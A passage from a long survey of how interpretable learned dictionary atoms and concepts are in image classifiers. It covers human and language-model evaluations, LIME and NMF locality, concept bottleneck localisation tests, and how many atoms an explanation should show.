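LCBM did better on all three tasks. Its lead reached 25% for finding the intruder and 64% for completing the set, and people gave its concepts more similar names. But these percentages are the largest differences observed, not averages, and the researchers were testing their own method. Nine questions per classifier can also cover only a few of the concepts learned from seven image collections.

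In one of their sample questions, they note, the intruder is the only bird among the five images and the only animal with a black coat. A participant who thinks the concept is "animals other than birds" and one who thinks it is "animals that aren't black" will both answer correctly, but they would disagree about whether a black dog fits the concept. A correct answer therefore shows that the participant noticed some regularity, which may not be the one the atom responds to. Further questions about the same atom would help if their intruders differed in other ways.

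### The naming test

Asking people to name an atom seems the most direct way to find out what they have understood. The answers are hard to score, however, because an atom discovered by an algorithm has no official name. Researchers therefore compare the answers with each other. They use a language-processing tool to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then calculate how close the lists are. The tool gives similar lists to words of similar meaning, so "beak" and "bill" count as near agreement although they share few letters.

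Elisha and colleagues used this measure in two ways to evaluate ConEx. As in the earlier experiment comparing NMF with PCA, the 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, here all from the same class. They also said which candidates they could recognise and described these in one or two words. The researchers then calculated how similar different people's descriptions of the same concept were, and how similar the descriptions of different concepts in the same class were. The first similarity should be high, because people should agree, and the second should be low, because agreement means little if people call everything "fur". ACE and MCD are two earlier methods for extracting concepts.

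| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people said they recognised | Name similarity, same concept | Name similarity, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The ranking of MCD and ACE depends on the measure. People said they recognised more of MCD's concepts than ACE's, though this difference could be chance, but they were significantly worse at matching MCD's. Names for different MCD concepts were also more alike than with either of the other methods (last column), so participants may have seen something familiar in each concept without being able to tell the concepts apart. If recognition had been the only measure, MCD would have ranked above ACE.

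The name similarities are most informative when one subtracts the last column from the one before it, which gives 0.24 for ConEx but only 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD. With the two older methods, people describing the same concept agreed only slightly more than people describing different ones. This is a poor result, given that participants said they recognised at least half of the concepts.

ConEx had an advantage in this test because its concepts begin as words. A language model lists attributes of a class, such as "floppy ears", and another system searches the images for them. ACE and MCD extract concepts without starting from words, and someone has to name them afterwards. Unsurprisingly, people agree more about concepts that had names from the start. However, ConEx cannot produce a concept that the language model has no words for, such as a texture that people recognise but cannot name.

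The matching scores are also hard to compare with chance, because participants could select up to three of the five candidates. Guessing might succeed from 20% to 60% of the time, depending on how the researchers counted multiple selections, so MCD's 34% may be no better than chance.

### Language models as labellers and judges

Dictionaries for large networks can contain many thousands of atoms, too many for people to test one by one, so researchers use language models for much of this work. Paulo and Belrose describe the usual procedure, which researchers developed mainly for atoms extracted from language models. A program runs a large collection of texts through the network and records how strongly each passage activates the atom. A language model then reads a sample of the activating passages and writes a short label, such as "references to female individuals".

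To score the label, a language model then receives only the label and some new passages, and predicts what the atom does. In simulation, the most demanding version, it predicts how strongly each word activates the atom. In detection scoring, it only predicts whether a passage activates the atom anywhere. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with a word highlighted and predicts whether that word activates the atom. A good score means the label is enough for detection.

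A bad score is harder to interpret, because the atom may have no coherent meaning or it may have one that the labeller missed. Laina and colleagues noted the same ambiguity in their test of descriptions, where a low score may be due to either the group of images or the text. The 2025 paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* examined labels that the language model GPT-4o had written for atoms and found that some were wrong.

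Words can also mislead when no language model wrote them. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) studies a network that processes both images and text, so it can name a visual atom by listing the words, from a vocabulary of 98,619, that activate the atom most. For most atoms, the words fit the images well. The images for one atom, "British", show currency, buildings and food, but the words are mostly names of cities. A person who saw only the words would probably look for cities in new images and miss the food.

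Paulo and Belrose avoid the ambiguity by leaving out the label. They showed people and language models the same sets of five passages and asked them to pick the one that did not activate an atom. The atoms came from sparse autoencoders for a small language model. Paulo and Belrose were themselves the human participants, and they chose correctly 65% of the time across 56 atoms. They scored over 80% on a third of the atoms and below 30%, close to chance, on one in seven.

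They then checked which automatic scores agreed with the human ones. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

| Automatic score | Correlation with human odd-one-out scores |
|---|---|
| Odd-one-out test taken by a language model | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing, based on a label | 0.69 |
| Detection scoring, based on a label | 0.50 |

Some of this gap arises because the language model in the first row did the same task as the people, while the other two did different tasks. Still, the kind of label-based score that researchers report most often can be a rather poor guide to whether people see a pattern. The two human labellers' scores had a correlation of 0.87 on a smaller set of atoms, so the best automatic score agreed with a person about as well as another person did.

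Studies from 2026 also report high agreement, but the figures depend on how the researchers calculate them. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the whole procedure for 30 atoms, writing labels and predicting activations. The language model GPT-5-mini matched 97.3% of their judgements, but the scores that atoms received from people and from the model correlated at only 0.74. The 97.3% may be so high because many of the judgements are easy. If 90 out of 100 passages obviously have nothing to do with an atom, two judges can reach 97% agreement while disagreeing on three of the ten passages that require any understanding.

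*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) shows how widely a language model and human experts can disagree about which atoms are valid. Of 723 candidate atoms, three psychologists accepted 138 and a language model accepted 286. The paper stresses that the model accepted 103 of the psychologists' 138 atoms, or 75%. But the psychologists had rejected the model's other 183 choices, or 64% of its total, so relying on the model alone would have produced a dictionary in which most of the "valid" atoms made no sense to the experts. In their final procedure, the researchers had a psychologist check the model's labels.

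The most recent comparison, in *From Input to Output* (2026), is more encouraging. Two people rated 40 atoms that an automatic system had also scored. The system's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.81 and 0.78. It agreed with them on whether an atom passed in 95% and 92.5% of cases, about as often as they agreed with each other (92.5%). The choice of judge still made a difference. When a different language model replaced the original judge for 250 atoms, the two models agreed on 87% of pass decisions for one type of score and 80% for another.

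None of these studies settles whether an atom is easy *for the interrogator* to understand. Their participants were researchers, psychologists and annotators recruited at a university. A language model trained on a great deal of radiology text may well label an atom "ground-glass opacity" correctly, then use the label to get a perfect detection score, but that score wouldn't measure what a patient would understand. Paulo and Belrose were somewhat reassured that people mostly scored higher than the model they used, Claude Sonnet 3.5, because this suggested that the model wasn't finding patterns too subtle for people. Today's models are much more capable, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison before drawing the same conclusion about them.

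### What the strongest examples conceal

Most of these tests and labels rely on the examples that activate an atom most strongly. Colin and colleagues drew their reference images from the top 150, and De Santis and colleagues illustrated each concept with the top seven. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models rated the coherence of 75 atoms and proposed names for them after reading only the 15 strongest passages for each. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.74. Such ratings, even when they agree, cannot show whether passages that activate the atom less strongly share the same theme.

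An explanation is about one particular input, which may activate the atom only moderately. For example, an atom might respond strongly to school buses and weakly to anything yellow. People who see its strongest examples will recognise school buses, agree on the name and pass a matching test. If the atom then appears in the explanation of why a picture was classified as a lemon, the interrogator will look for a bus, although the atom is responding to the lemon's colour.

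Paulo and Belrose tested how much an atom's meaning changes with activation strength. They divided each atom's activating passages into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and took all four matching passages in a question from the same group. People found the intruder 78% of the time with the strongest passages, compared with 65% overall. Accuracy with the weakest passages was still well above guessing, and the clearest atoms remained clear at every strength. So weak activations carry some meaning, but they are harder to understand than the examples people usually see.

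In a second version, all five passages activated the atom, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. If an atom meant the same thing at every strength, no one should find the intruder more often than chance, which is 20%. A language model picked out a very weak passage among four very strong ones 51% of the time, so for many atoms the weak examples differ noticeably from the strong ones. Paulo and Belrose rule out the hypothesis that most atoms are simply on or off for a single meaning.

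*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the odd-one-out test across the full range of strengths to atoms from Boltz-1, a network that works with proteins. Of 141 atoms, 61 did better than chance by the usual statistical standard, compared with about seven expected by luck alone. The paper uses a stricter standard and counts an atom as interpretable only if at least half of the answers are correct.

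Another way to avoid depending on the strongest examples is to compare an atom with descriptions that people have already attached to a whole collection of images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), using attributes such as "striped belly" in pictures of birds. They counted an atom as present in every image that activated it, however weakly, and looked for the atoms whose presence best matched each attribute. Sometimes matching an attribute took more than one atom, for instance if one responded to stripes and another to bellies.

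They then checked the matches with pairs of artificial images that differed in a single attribute. For example, if the only change is that a bird's plain belly becomes striped, the atoms matched to "striped belly" should switch on. This guards against atoms that seem to track stripes only because striped birds tend to appear against a certain background. As a control, they scored untrained dictionaries of random numbers. Of all the measures they tried, only their own two reliably distinguished trained dictionaries from random ones, so a good score on one of the others is weak evidence that people can understand the atoms.

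The method relies on work the annotators have already done, so it needs no new participants, but it can only identify atoms that correspond to something on their list. An atom for the texture that lychees and basketballs share would not count as understandable unless someone had included that texture.

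## What it means for an atom to be local

In 2019 Apicella and colleagues used the phrase "local properties" in quotation marks without defining it. Researchers use "local" in several senses, and an atom or an explanation can be local in one sense but not in another.

### Four uses of the word

Most literally, an atom can be local in area, meaning that its bright pixels lie close together in a small part of the picture, like those of a sleeve. This depends only on the atom, so a researcher can check it before anyone asks for an explanation.

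"Local" can also mean that an atom describes the particular input. A fox's orange colour is local in this sense, even though it covers much of the picture. The stroke that the mediator returned to explain why a handwritten 4 was not a 9 is small, but it isn't local in this sense because it doesn't appear in the picture.

A whole explanation is usually called "local" if it explains one decision. A global explanation, such as a prototype, explains a class or the classifier's behaviour in general. A heat map is local in this sense even when it highlights the whole image.

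Finally, an approximation of a classifier is local if it holds only for inputs close to a given one, just as a straight line can approximate a short stretch of a curve.

The second criterion requires atoms that are small in area and describe the input. The 2019 paper also calls its explanations local, but in the sense that each one accounts for a single decision. This sense does not require an approximation that holds near the input.

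The method meets these requirements to different degrees. Each explanation accounts for one decision, because the mediator runs a new search for every picture. It describes the input only roughly, because the atoms come from a dictionary learned beforehand. The interrogator sees a typical sleeve rather than the sleeve of this T-shirt, and the distance term only favours atoms that together resemble the picture. The size of the atoms depends on how the researcher learns the dictionary, and the Naples group's choices did not always make them small.

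### LIME's neighbourhood and its patches

The best-known local approximation is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any classifier. Having divided the picture into superpixels, it makes many copies in which a random selection of these patches is grey, submits them to the classifier and records the probability of the class in question. It then looks for a simple formula $g$ that predicts these probabilities by adding up one number for each patch that is still visible. The formula should minimise

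$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the altered copy $z$, $z'$ lists which patches are visible in it, and $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original picture $x$. Copies close to the original count most, and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. To keep the explanation short, LIME fixes how many patches receive a number, using ten in one example with photographs.

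The width of the neighbourhood can change the explanation a great deal. Suppose a picture has two patches, a head and a tail, and either is enough for the classifier to recognise a fox:

| Visible patches | Probability of "fox" |
|---|---|
| Head and tail | 0.90 |
| Head only | 0.85 |
| Tail only | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

In a narrow neighbourhood, the last row has almost no weight, and the best formula gives each patch 0.05. If all four rows have equal weight, it gives each patch 0.40. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the effect of removing one patch, while the second averages over larger changes.

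Explanation Maximization also stays close to the input, through its distance term, but it looks for one composed picture with a high score and does not record how the classifier behaves around it. A coefficient of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that the probability would fall by 0.4 if the atom were removed.

In their later method, Apicella and colleagues write LIME's patches and the Naples atoms in the same form, as a sum of elements multiplied by coefficients. For patches, every coefficient is 1 and the sum reproduces the picture exactly. The patches of a picture therefore form a dictionary that is useful only for that picture.

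Patches arguably meet the locality criterion better than atoms do. They are small, connected and cut from the input itself, whereas a composition of atoms usually reproduces the input with some error. But a dictionary of atoms makes the explanations of different pictures comparable. It can also supply a part that the picture lacks and that no patch of it could show, such as the stroke that would turn a 4 into a 9.

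Learning a dictionary from a large collection of images takes a lot of computation, though. Apicella and colleagues therefore tested their later method with atoms only on a simpler collection of faces, although they tested it with patches on photographs of varied objects.

### When factorization finds parts

Although nothing in the NMF algorithm refers to parts, it tends to group pixels that are bright in the same pictures, because a single atom can then account for all of them. If the nose pixels vary together from face to face, and the mouth pixels vary separately, then a nose atom and a mouth atom reconstruct the faces efficiently. Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung made the method famous in 1999 by applying it to a collection of faces and obtaining atoms that showed eyes, noses and mouths.

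Hoyer reproduced this result, then ran the same algorithm on a second collection in which the faces were less well aligned. This time each atom spread over the whole face. Alignment matters because an atom is a fixed set of pixels. If the nose appears in a slightly different place in every photograph, no fixed set of pixels corresponds to it.

Hoyer restored the parts by constraining the sparseness of the atoms. As he raised it from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.75 on the poorly aligned faces, the atoms changed from whole faces to parts of faces. He also made the parts disappear from the well-aligned collection, either by setting the sparseness of the atoms to only 0.2 or by leaving the atoms unconstrained and setting the sparseness of the coefficients to 0.8. In the second case each atom can appear in only a few pictures, so it has to account for more of each one.

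In the 2019 dictionaries for clothes, either the atoms or the coefficients were sparse. Where sparse coefficients won, Hoyer's result suggests that the atoms may have shown nearly whole garments. This is one possible reason why some of the group's atoms show "a shoe shape", but the paper doesn't report which option won for which garment.

The effect also depends on the images. When Hoyer applied ordinary NMF to small patches of natural photographs, it produced round blobs. NMF with sparse coefficients produced short edges and lines, which are better candidates for local features.

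Constraining sparseness makes atoms smaller, but it cannot ensure they are the right parts. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden (2003) asked when the algorithm recovers the parts actually used to compose the pictures. One obstacle is that several dictionaries may fit equally well. Take two two-pixel pictures, (2, 1) and (1, 2). The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are single pixels, reproduce them exactly. So do the atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are the whole pictures, and many pairs in between. If the collection also contains the pictures (1, 0) and (0, 1), only the single-pixel atoms reproduce all four, because a sum of non-negative atoms can leave a pixel black only if every atom in the sum is black there. Donoho and Stodden show that several dictionaries always fit equally well when every pixel is at least slightly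 bright in every picture.

The correct parts are provably the only solution when three conditions hold and the researcher chooses the right number of atoms.

1. Each picture is a sum of non-negative parts, and each part appears in one of several positions.
2. Each part in each position has at least one pixel that no other part or position lights up.
3. The collection contains every combination of parts and positions.

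The Swimmer test collection consists of stick figures with a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb can take four positions, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 pictures. NMF found all 16 combinations of limb and position. It represented the left arm as four atoms, one for each position, rather than as a single atom, so an interrogator would have to recognise that all four show the same arm.

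The torso breaks the rules because it is the same in every picture, and faint copies of it appeared in several of the limb atoms. Adding the torso to all four left-arm atoms still leaves exactly one torso in every composed picture, because every figure has its left arm in exactly one position. The pictures therefore provide no evidence that the torso is separate from the arm.

Natural pictures violate Donoho and Stodden's conditions more seriously. Foxes with a muzzle almost always have ears too, so a collection of fox pictures contains few of the combinations that would separate ears from muzzles. The Naples group's separate dictionaries for each kind of clothing have a similar problem. In a collection of only T-shirts, the body of the shirt is almost as constant as the swimmer's torso, so it may well end up in the same atoms as the sleeves. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary.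 Lee and Seung's algorithm found recognisable parts of faces even though the faces did not come in every combination of nose and mouth.

### The case for local atoms

The Naples papers' remarks about the parts that people notice suggest an argument for locality, though the papers do not set it out in full. People see objects as made of parts. Each part has a place in the picture, so the mediator can point to it. Parts also recur, so a person who has understood a sleeve atom in one T-shirt can use it again for the next. An explanation should therefore consist of parts, which are local.

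People see parts, but they also see other things. They can recognise a fox by its outline even when it is too far away to make out its ears. So the first premise supports allowing parts in explanations, but not excluding everything else.

The premise about pointing is true but limited, because a place has many properties, as the heat maps of the woodpecker's head showed. An atom is somewhat less ambiguous than a highlighted patch, because a sleeve atom shows a length and a shape without the pattern of any particular T-shirt.

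The premise that atoms recur across images is weaker when the atoms are made of pixels. The same sleeve atom can recur in pictures of clothes that all have the same size and position. But in ordinary photographs, a fox may face left or right and stand near or far away, and each case needs its own ear atom.

The argument also requires that the classifier's decisions depend on parts. If a decision depends on the overall outline, a mediator with local atoms will omit the outline or break it up, even if people naturally think in parts.

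### Properties without a place of their own

A definition of the region a property occupies helps show which properties are hard to capture with local atoms. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) defines the local region of a concept as a minimal set of input features, such as pixels, that fully predicts whether the concept is present. This definition gives roughly the following results for six awkward cases.

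| Property | Example | Region that settles it | What local atoms show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | a round outline | the whole outline | separate arcs |
| Symmetry | matching wings | both wings | two wings, but not that they match |
| Texture | fur | any patch that is large enough | a sample from one place |
| Number | exactly three buttons | the whole garment, to rule out a fourth | three buttons |
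| Spatial relation | eyes above a mouth | eyes and mouth | each part in its position |
| Missing part | no sleeves | the places where sleeves would be | nothing |

Texture is the least serious of these cases because a single patch is enough to recognise it. However, showing only one patch may wrongly suggest that the fur matters only there.

Local atoms can also show some spatial relations. Each Naples atom is a full-sized picture with the part in its usual position, so several atoms together show how the parts are arranged. But they can't show whether the arrangement mattered to the classifier, because the same atoms would appear if it had responded to eyes and a mouth anywhere in the picture.

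A missing part occupies a small region, but atoms that can only add cannot show its absence, because an atom that plays no role drops out of the explanation. The contrastive version solves this when the interrogator has a foil in mind. When asked why trousers were not a jumper, the mediator of Apicella and colleagues returned long sleeves, which the interrogator can see are absent. Someone who asks only why the picture shows trousers would not learn that the lack of sleeves mattered.

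Symmetry creates a deeper problem, which pictures of two pixels are enough to show. The pictures (0, 0) and (1, 1) are symmetric, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are not. Suppose an explanation scores a picture by starting from a constant $c$, then adding $a$ if the first pixel is 1 and $b$ if the second pixel is 1. The symmetric pictures then score $c$ and $a + b + c$, and the other two score $a + c$ and $b + c$. Both pairs add up to $a + b + 2c$, so the symmetric pictures cannot both score higher than both of the others. Separate contributions from each pixel therefore cannot express that the two sides match, whatever their values.

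Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME has limits of this kind. Patches cannot explain a classifier that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, since the tone covers the whole image. If the classifier is far from additive even near the input, there may be no faithful explanation of the form LIME uses.

Raman and colleagues exclude such global concepts because, when a concept's local region is the whole image, nothing lies outside it and every system automatically respects the concept's locality. Their results, and those of the studies that followed, therefore concern concepts whose local region is smaller than the image.

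### Measuring the area of an atom

The simplest test of locality is to measure how much of the picture an atom covers. Hoyer's sparseness gives an approximate measure of this, but it does not capture whether the bright pixels are scattered.

An atom can also have a high sparseness when it contains two parts. A Swimmer picture has 32 × 32 pixels, so an atom that shows one limb with 6 equally bright pixels has a sparseness of 0.95. If the atom also contained the complete torso at the same brightness, its sparseness would still be 0.90. A person who looked at the atom would notice both parts at once, and so would a program that compared it with the outlines of known parts.

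An atom that passes every test of area can still have a coefficient that depends on the rest of the picture. In the four-pixel example, atom 1 was (1, 1, 0, 0) and atom 3 was (1, 0, 1, 0). If the mediator only has to reproduce the input as closely as possible, the coefficient of atom 1 is 1 for the input (1, 1, 0, 1). If the third pixel, which atom 1 does not cover, is then brightened to 1, the best reconstruction uses ⅔ of atom 1 and ⅔ of atom 3, because both atoms brighten the first pixel. The coefficient of atom 1 falls by a third although the region it covers has not changed. In the full method, the coefficients also depend on the classifier's response to the whole composed picture, so distant pixels can also influence them through that response.

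### Changing the rest of the picture

Most research on this kind of dependence concerns concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict a list of concepts, such as "grey tail" or "curved beak", and then predict a class from those concept predictions alone. The predicted concepts serve as the explanation, so they play the role that atoms play for the Naples mediator. Each concept has a detector, the part of the network that detects whether the concept is present. A detector for tail colour should respond only to changes in the tail.

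Raman and colleagues tested this in three ways. They searched outside the local region for the change that shifted the prediction most, even if the result didn't look like a real picture. They compared pictures that agreed on one concept and differed in others. They also blacked out either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept.

The first experiment used simple pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, each shape independent of the others. Detectors with three to seven layers learned the task perfectly. Yet changing only pixels outside the relevant shape could shift their predictions by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth appeared to be responsible, since the pattern remained in networks with the same number of parameters.

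Such specially constructed changes show what *can* influence a detector, which may differ from what normally does. In comparisons between ordinary pictures of shapes, the largest shifts averaged only 0.06 when the training data had contained half of all possible combinations. The average was 0.14 for both bird photographs and photographs of everyday scenes. The comparison is less clean in real photographs, because two birds with grey tails also differ in the tails themselves.

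The most worrying result for the birds was that blacking out the part a concept referred to changed predictions by 0.113 on average, barely more than the 0.107 from blacking out an unrelated part. In one example the detector still predicted the colour of the tail after the tail was blacked out, presumably from the body or head. For the everyday scenes, where the concepts were whole objects such as bowls and spoons, the gap was larger, at 0.144 against 0.095.

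A detector can be accurate without using the right part because the features of birds go together. Raman and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such a detector. Suppose that $s$ other facts, such as "black head", each hold in at least a share $\beta$ of the pictures, and that each predicts the tail colour with an error of at most $\alpha$ where it holds. A detector that uses only these facts can then have an error of at most

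$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.5$ and four such facts, this comes to about 0.11, so the detector would be right about 89% of the time without ever using the tail. (The second term assumes that the facts occur independently of each other.)

The three tests can disagree about the same network. On the simple shapes, the standard model with seven layers had the largest possible shift, 1.0, in the search for the worst change. But it did well when the researchers blacked out regions, with a change of 0.500 for the relevant shape and 0.052 for the others. A newer design, the concept embedding model, shifted less in the search for the worst change (0.724), but in the blackout test it hardly distinguished between the relevant shape (0.380) and the others (0.355). Whether the newer design is more local depends on which changes the interrogator cares about.

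None of these experiments settles whether classifiers rely on the arrangement of parts. A detector that infers the colour of the tail from the head uses the wrong part, but that part may still be small. A direct test would rearrange the parts without altering them. A network that merely added up evidence from separate small patches would give a fox with shuffled parts nearly the same score as an intact fox, and local atoms would suit it well. If the score fell sharply instead, local atoms would leave out the arrangement of parts, which matters to the network's output.

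### Comparing evidence with annotated parts

One drawback of blacking out part of a picture is that the blacked-out area is unusual in a photograph. Raman and colleagues obtained similar results when they filled the area with an average value instead. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving the picture intact. It makes a heat map for each concept and calculates what share of the map's positive values falls inside the region that people have marked as the relevant part. If 30% of the weight for "curved beak" lies on the beak, the score is 0.30.

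They tested six kinds of concept bottleneck model. Five of the six predicted the concepts correctly at least 95% of the time in all three image collections. The overlap scores were much lower, and they varied with the technique that produced the heat map:

| Heat-map technique | Birds (CUB) | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.26–0.40 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53–0.68 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.08–0.10 |
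| Input×Gradient | 0.22–0.29 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.05–0.06 |

On the bird images, one technique puts most of the evidence on the correct part, while the other two put most of it elsewhere for the same networks. The models' ranking also changes, and the model with the lowest score under Grad-CAM ties for the highest under Input×Gradient. A low score may therefore result as much from a coarse heat map as from a detector that uses the wrong region.

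The size of the part also affects the score. A heat map spread evenly over the picture would get a score equal to the part's share of the area, so 0.06 would be a good result for an eye and a poor one for a torso. This makes the collections hard to compare, since many of the parts in PartImageNet and Pascal-Part are small.

Alshami and colleagues also tested the models on artificial bird pictures with a single attribute replaced. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than guessing, and the absence of the old one in 50% to 61%. This result doesn't depend on heat maps, and it supports the suspicion that the detectors had learned which attributes usually belong to a species. They would then assign a species' usual attributes to a bird that otherwise looks like that species.

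### Training detectors to use the right region

Concept bottleneck models commonly average their internal features over all positions before scoring a concept, so nothing in the scoring step ties "grey tail" to the place where the tail is. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) describes this design and tries to improve it by adding training objectives meant to base each concept on its relevant region.

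Restricting the network to small patches is not enough to make its concepts local either. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined BagNet, which draws each piece of evidence from a limited area. About 95% of the concept activations were in the right place by a loose standard, which shows little more than that they were on the bird. They were more often near the right part of the bird when the network was trained on labels for each individual photograph, especially by stricter standards. The audit counted only concepts the network correctly predicted as present, so it doesn't show where the evidence came from when the network detected a part that wasn't there.

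The largest improvement comes from showing the network during training where each concept is. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) did this with annotated regions, and its model localised concepts better than every competing model on all six collections with such annotations. For regions covering less than 1% of the picture, its model's hit rate was 83.8%, against 38.8% to 52.1% for three competitors. Removing the training objectives for regions, without changing the network's design, made localisation much worse.

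This solution requires people to decide in advance which parts exist and mark them in the pictures. NMF does not require this, but its atoms may not correspond to parts that anyone would have marked.

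## How few atoms are few enough

The 2019 paper does not specify how many atoms count as few. The answer depends partly on what one counts. A dictionary might hold 200 atoms, a picture might use 30 of them, the mediator might show five, and the interrogator might see a single shape.

### Four counts

Dictionary size is the number of atoms available for composing any picture. The Naples group mostly used 200, while *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) gives an example with 800 for the same handwritten digits. Size matters little to someone who reads one explanation, because they never see most of the dictionary, but a reader of many explanations has to learn to recognise each atom as it turns up. A larger dictionary can also make each explanation shorter, because its atoms can be more specialised. At the extreme, a dictionary with one atom for every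 training picture would give single-atom explanations, which would be prototypes again.

An image uses an atom when that atom's coefficient for the image is non-zero. In *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (2020), an image typically used about 4% of the dictionary's atoms, which would be eight out of 200, or 32 out of 800.

The atoms shown are the ones the mediator presents to the interrogator, and the designer usually sets their number. The Naples group chose five.

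A chunk is whatever a person treats as one unit. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine chunks to someone who reads them one by one, but three to someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Similarly, the atoms that the Naples mediator returned for a handwritten 4 formed two crossing lines, which most people would remember as one cross. A single unfamiliar atom can also take up several chunks, if the interrogator has to remember it as "a curve with a sort of hook and a dot above".

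As worded, the criterion limits the number of atoms shown, but the psychological reasons for it mostly concern chunks. A mediator can count the atoms it shows but not the chunks, because chunks depend on what the interrogator already knows.

### What the top five leave out

Suppose a mediator explains two pictures with the same dictionary of 200 atoms, and the coefficients add up to 3.0 in both cases.

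| | Five largest coefficients | Other non-zero coefficients | Share of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 10 atoms at 0.02 | 2.8 of 3.0, or 93% |
| Picture B | 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 | 50 atoms at 0.05 | 0.5 of 3.0, or 17% |

The interrogator sees five small images for each picture, but these show nearly everything the mediator used for picture A and only a sixth of it for picture B. The Naples papers partly guard against this by printing the weighted sum of the five atoms next to them. For picture B the sum would be a faint fragment, which an attentive interrogator would notice.

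Real lists can fall between these two. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an explanation of why a classifier labelled a scene "bedroom" as a weighted sum of 37 concepts, from "bed" at +4.2 to "flower" at −0.1. The five largest are bed, coffee table, sky, sofa and drinking glass, which together make up 40% of the total weight, ignoring signs.

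A high sparseness setting doesn't solve the problem. With 200 coefficients, a Hoyer sparseness of 0.8 is compatible with 13 equally weighted atoms, and any five would carry only 38% of the weight. A mediator could instead show as many atoms as it takes to reach a fixed share of the weight, say 80%. It would then show four atoms for picture A and 43 for picture B. A list of 43 atoms is useless as an explanation, but readers would at least learn that this dictionary provides no short explanation for picture B.

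Even a 93% share has limited meaning, because an atom can have a large coefficient even if the classifier ignores it, as in the four-pixel example.

### Memory, simplicity and selection

Researchers who want a specific number of atoms often turn to studies of short-term memory. George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and Nelson Cowan's 2001 review has "the magical number 4" in its title. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers to support the claim that focusing on necessary features reduces the load on the reader. A designer who relies on these two papers could choose any limit from four to seven atoms, or up to nine with Miller's "plus or minus two".

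These limits apply only loosely to explanations, because an explanation usually stays on the screen, where the interrogator can look back at it, while the material in a memory test disappears. Memory matters more when the interrogator has to make comparisons. A contrastive explanation with five atoms for each of two classes contains ten atoms, and the interrogator must work out which of them differ. Memory also matters when the interrogator wants to apply what they learned from one picture to the next.

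A separate argument appeals to what people like. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarises 2007 work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo as showing that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. If a mediator shortens an explanation by dropping something the classifier relied on, the explanation becomes simpler but less likely to be right, so Lombrozo's finding gives no reason to prefer it. People may also like an explanation without learning much from it.

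Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences finds that people rarely give or expect a complete list of causes. They select a few, but not by how much each one contributed. Someone explaining a house fire mentions the cigarette and leaves out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. A mediator that ranks atoms by coefficient might put four legs first when explaining why a picture shows a fox, because legs take up a lot of the picture. A person asked why the animal is a fox and not a cat would be unlikely to mention the legs, because cats have four legs too. The survey therefore supports short explanations only if the mediator also selects atoms that are relevant to the question.

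Lage and colleagues conclude that the psychological literature suggests some limit but cannot answer "how sparse?" for machine learning, which takes experiments.

### Timing people as explanations grow

The same group ran two large series of such experiments. For the earlier one, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, 2018) recruited 600 people online and told them about a system that had learned aliens' tastes or medical needs. They used aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. Each explanation was a list of rules, for instance that a sad alien wants vegetables and candy, or spices. Participants read the rules, some observations about an alien and a recommendation, then judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

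The researchers varied the number of lines from two to ten and the number of newly defined concepts from one to five. One rule might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later rule would mention "windy". In some versions, the researchers replaced the new word in the later rule with its definition.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people for a similar series with two further tasks. In one, participants made a recommendation themselves, and in the other they worked out whether the answer would be different if one observation were different. The table gives the estimated effect, in seconds, of each change on the time people took to answer correctly.

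| Change to the explanation | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Definitions written into the rules | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

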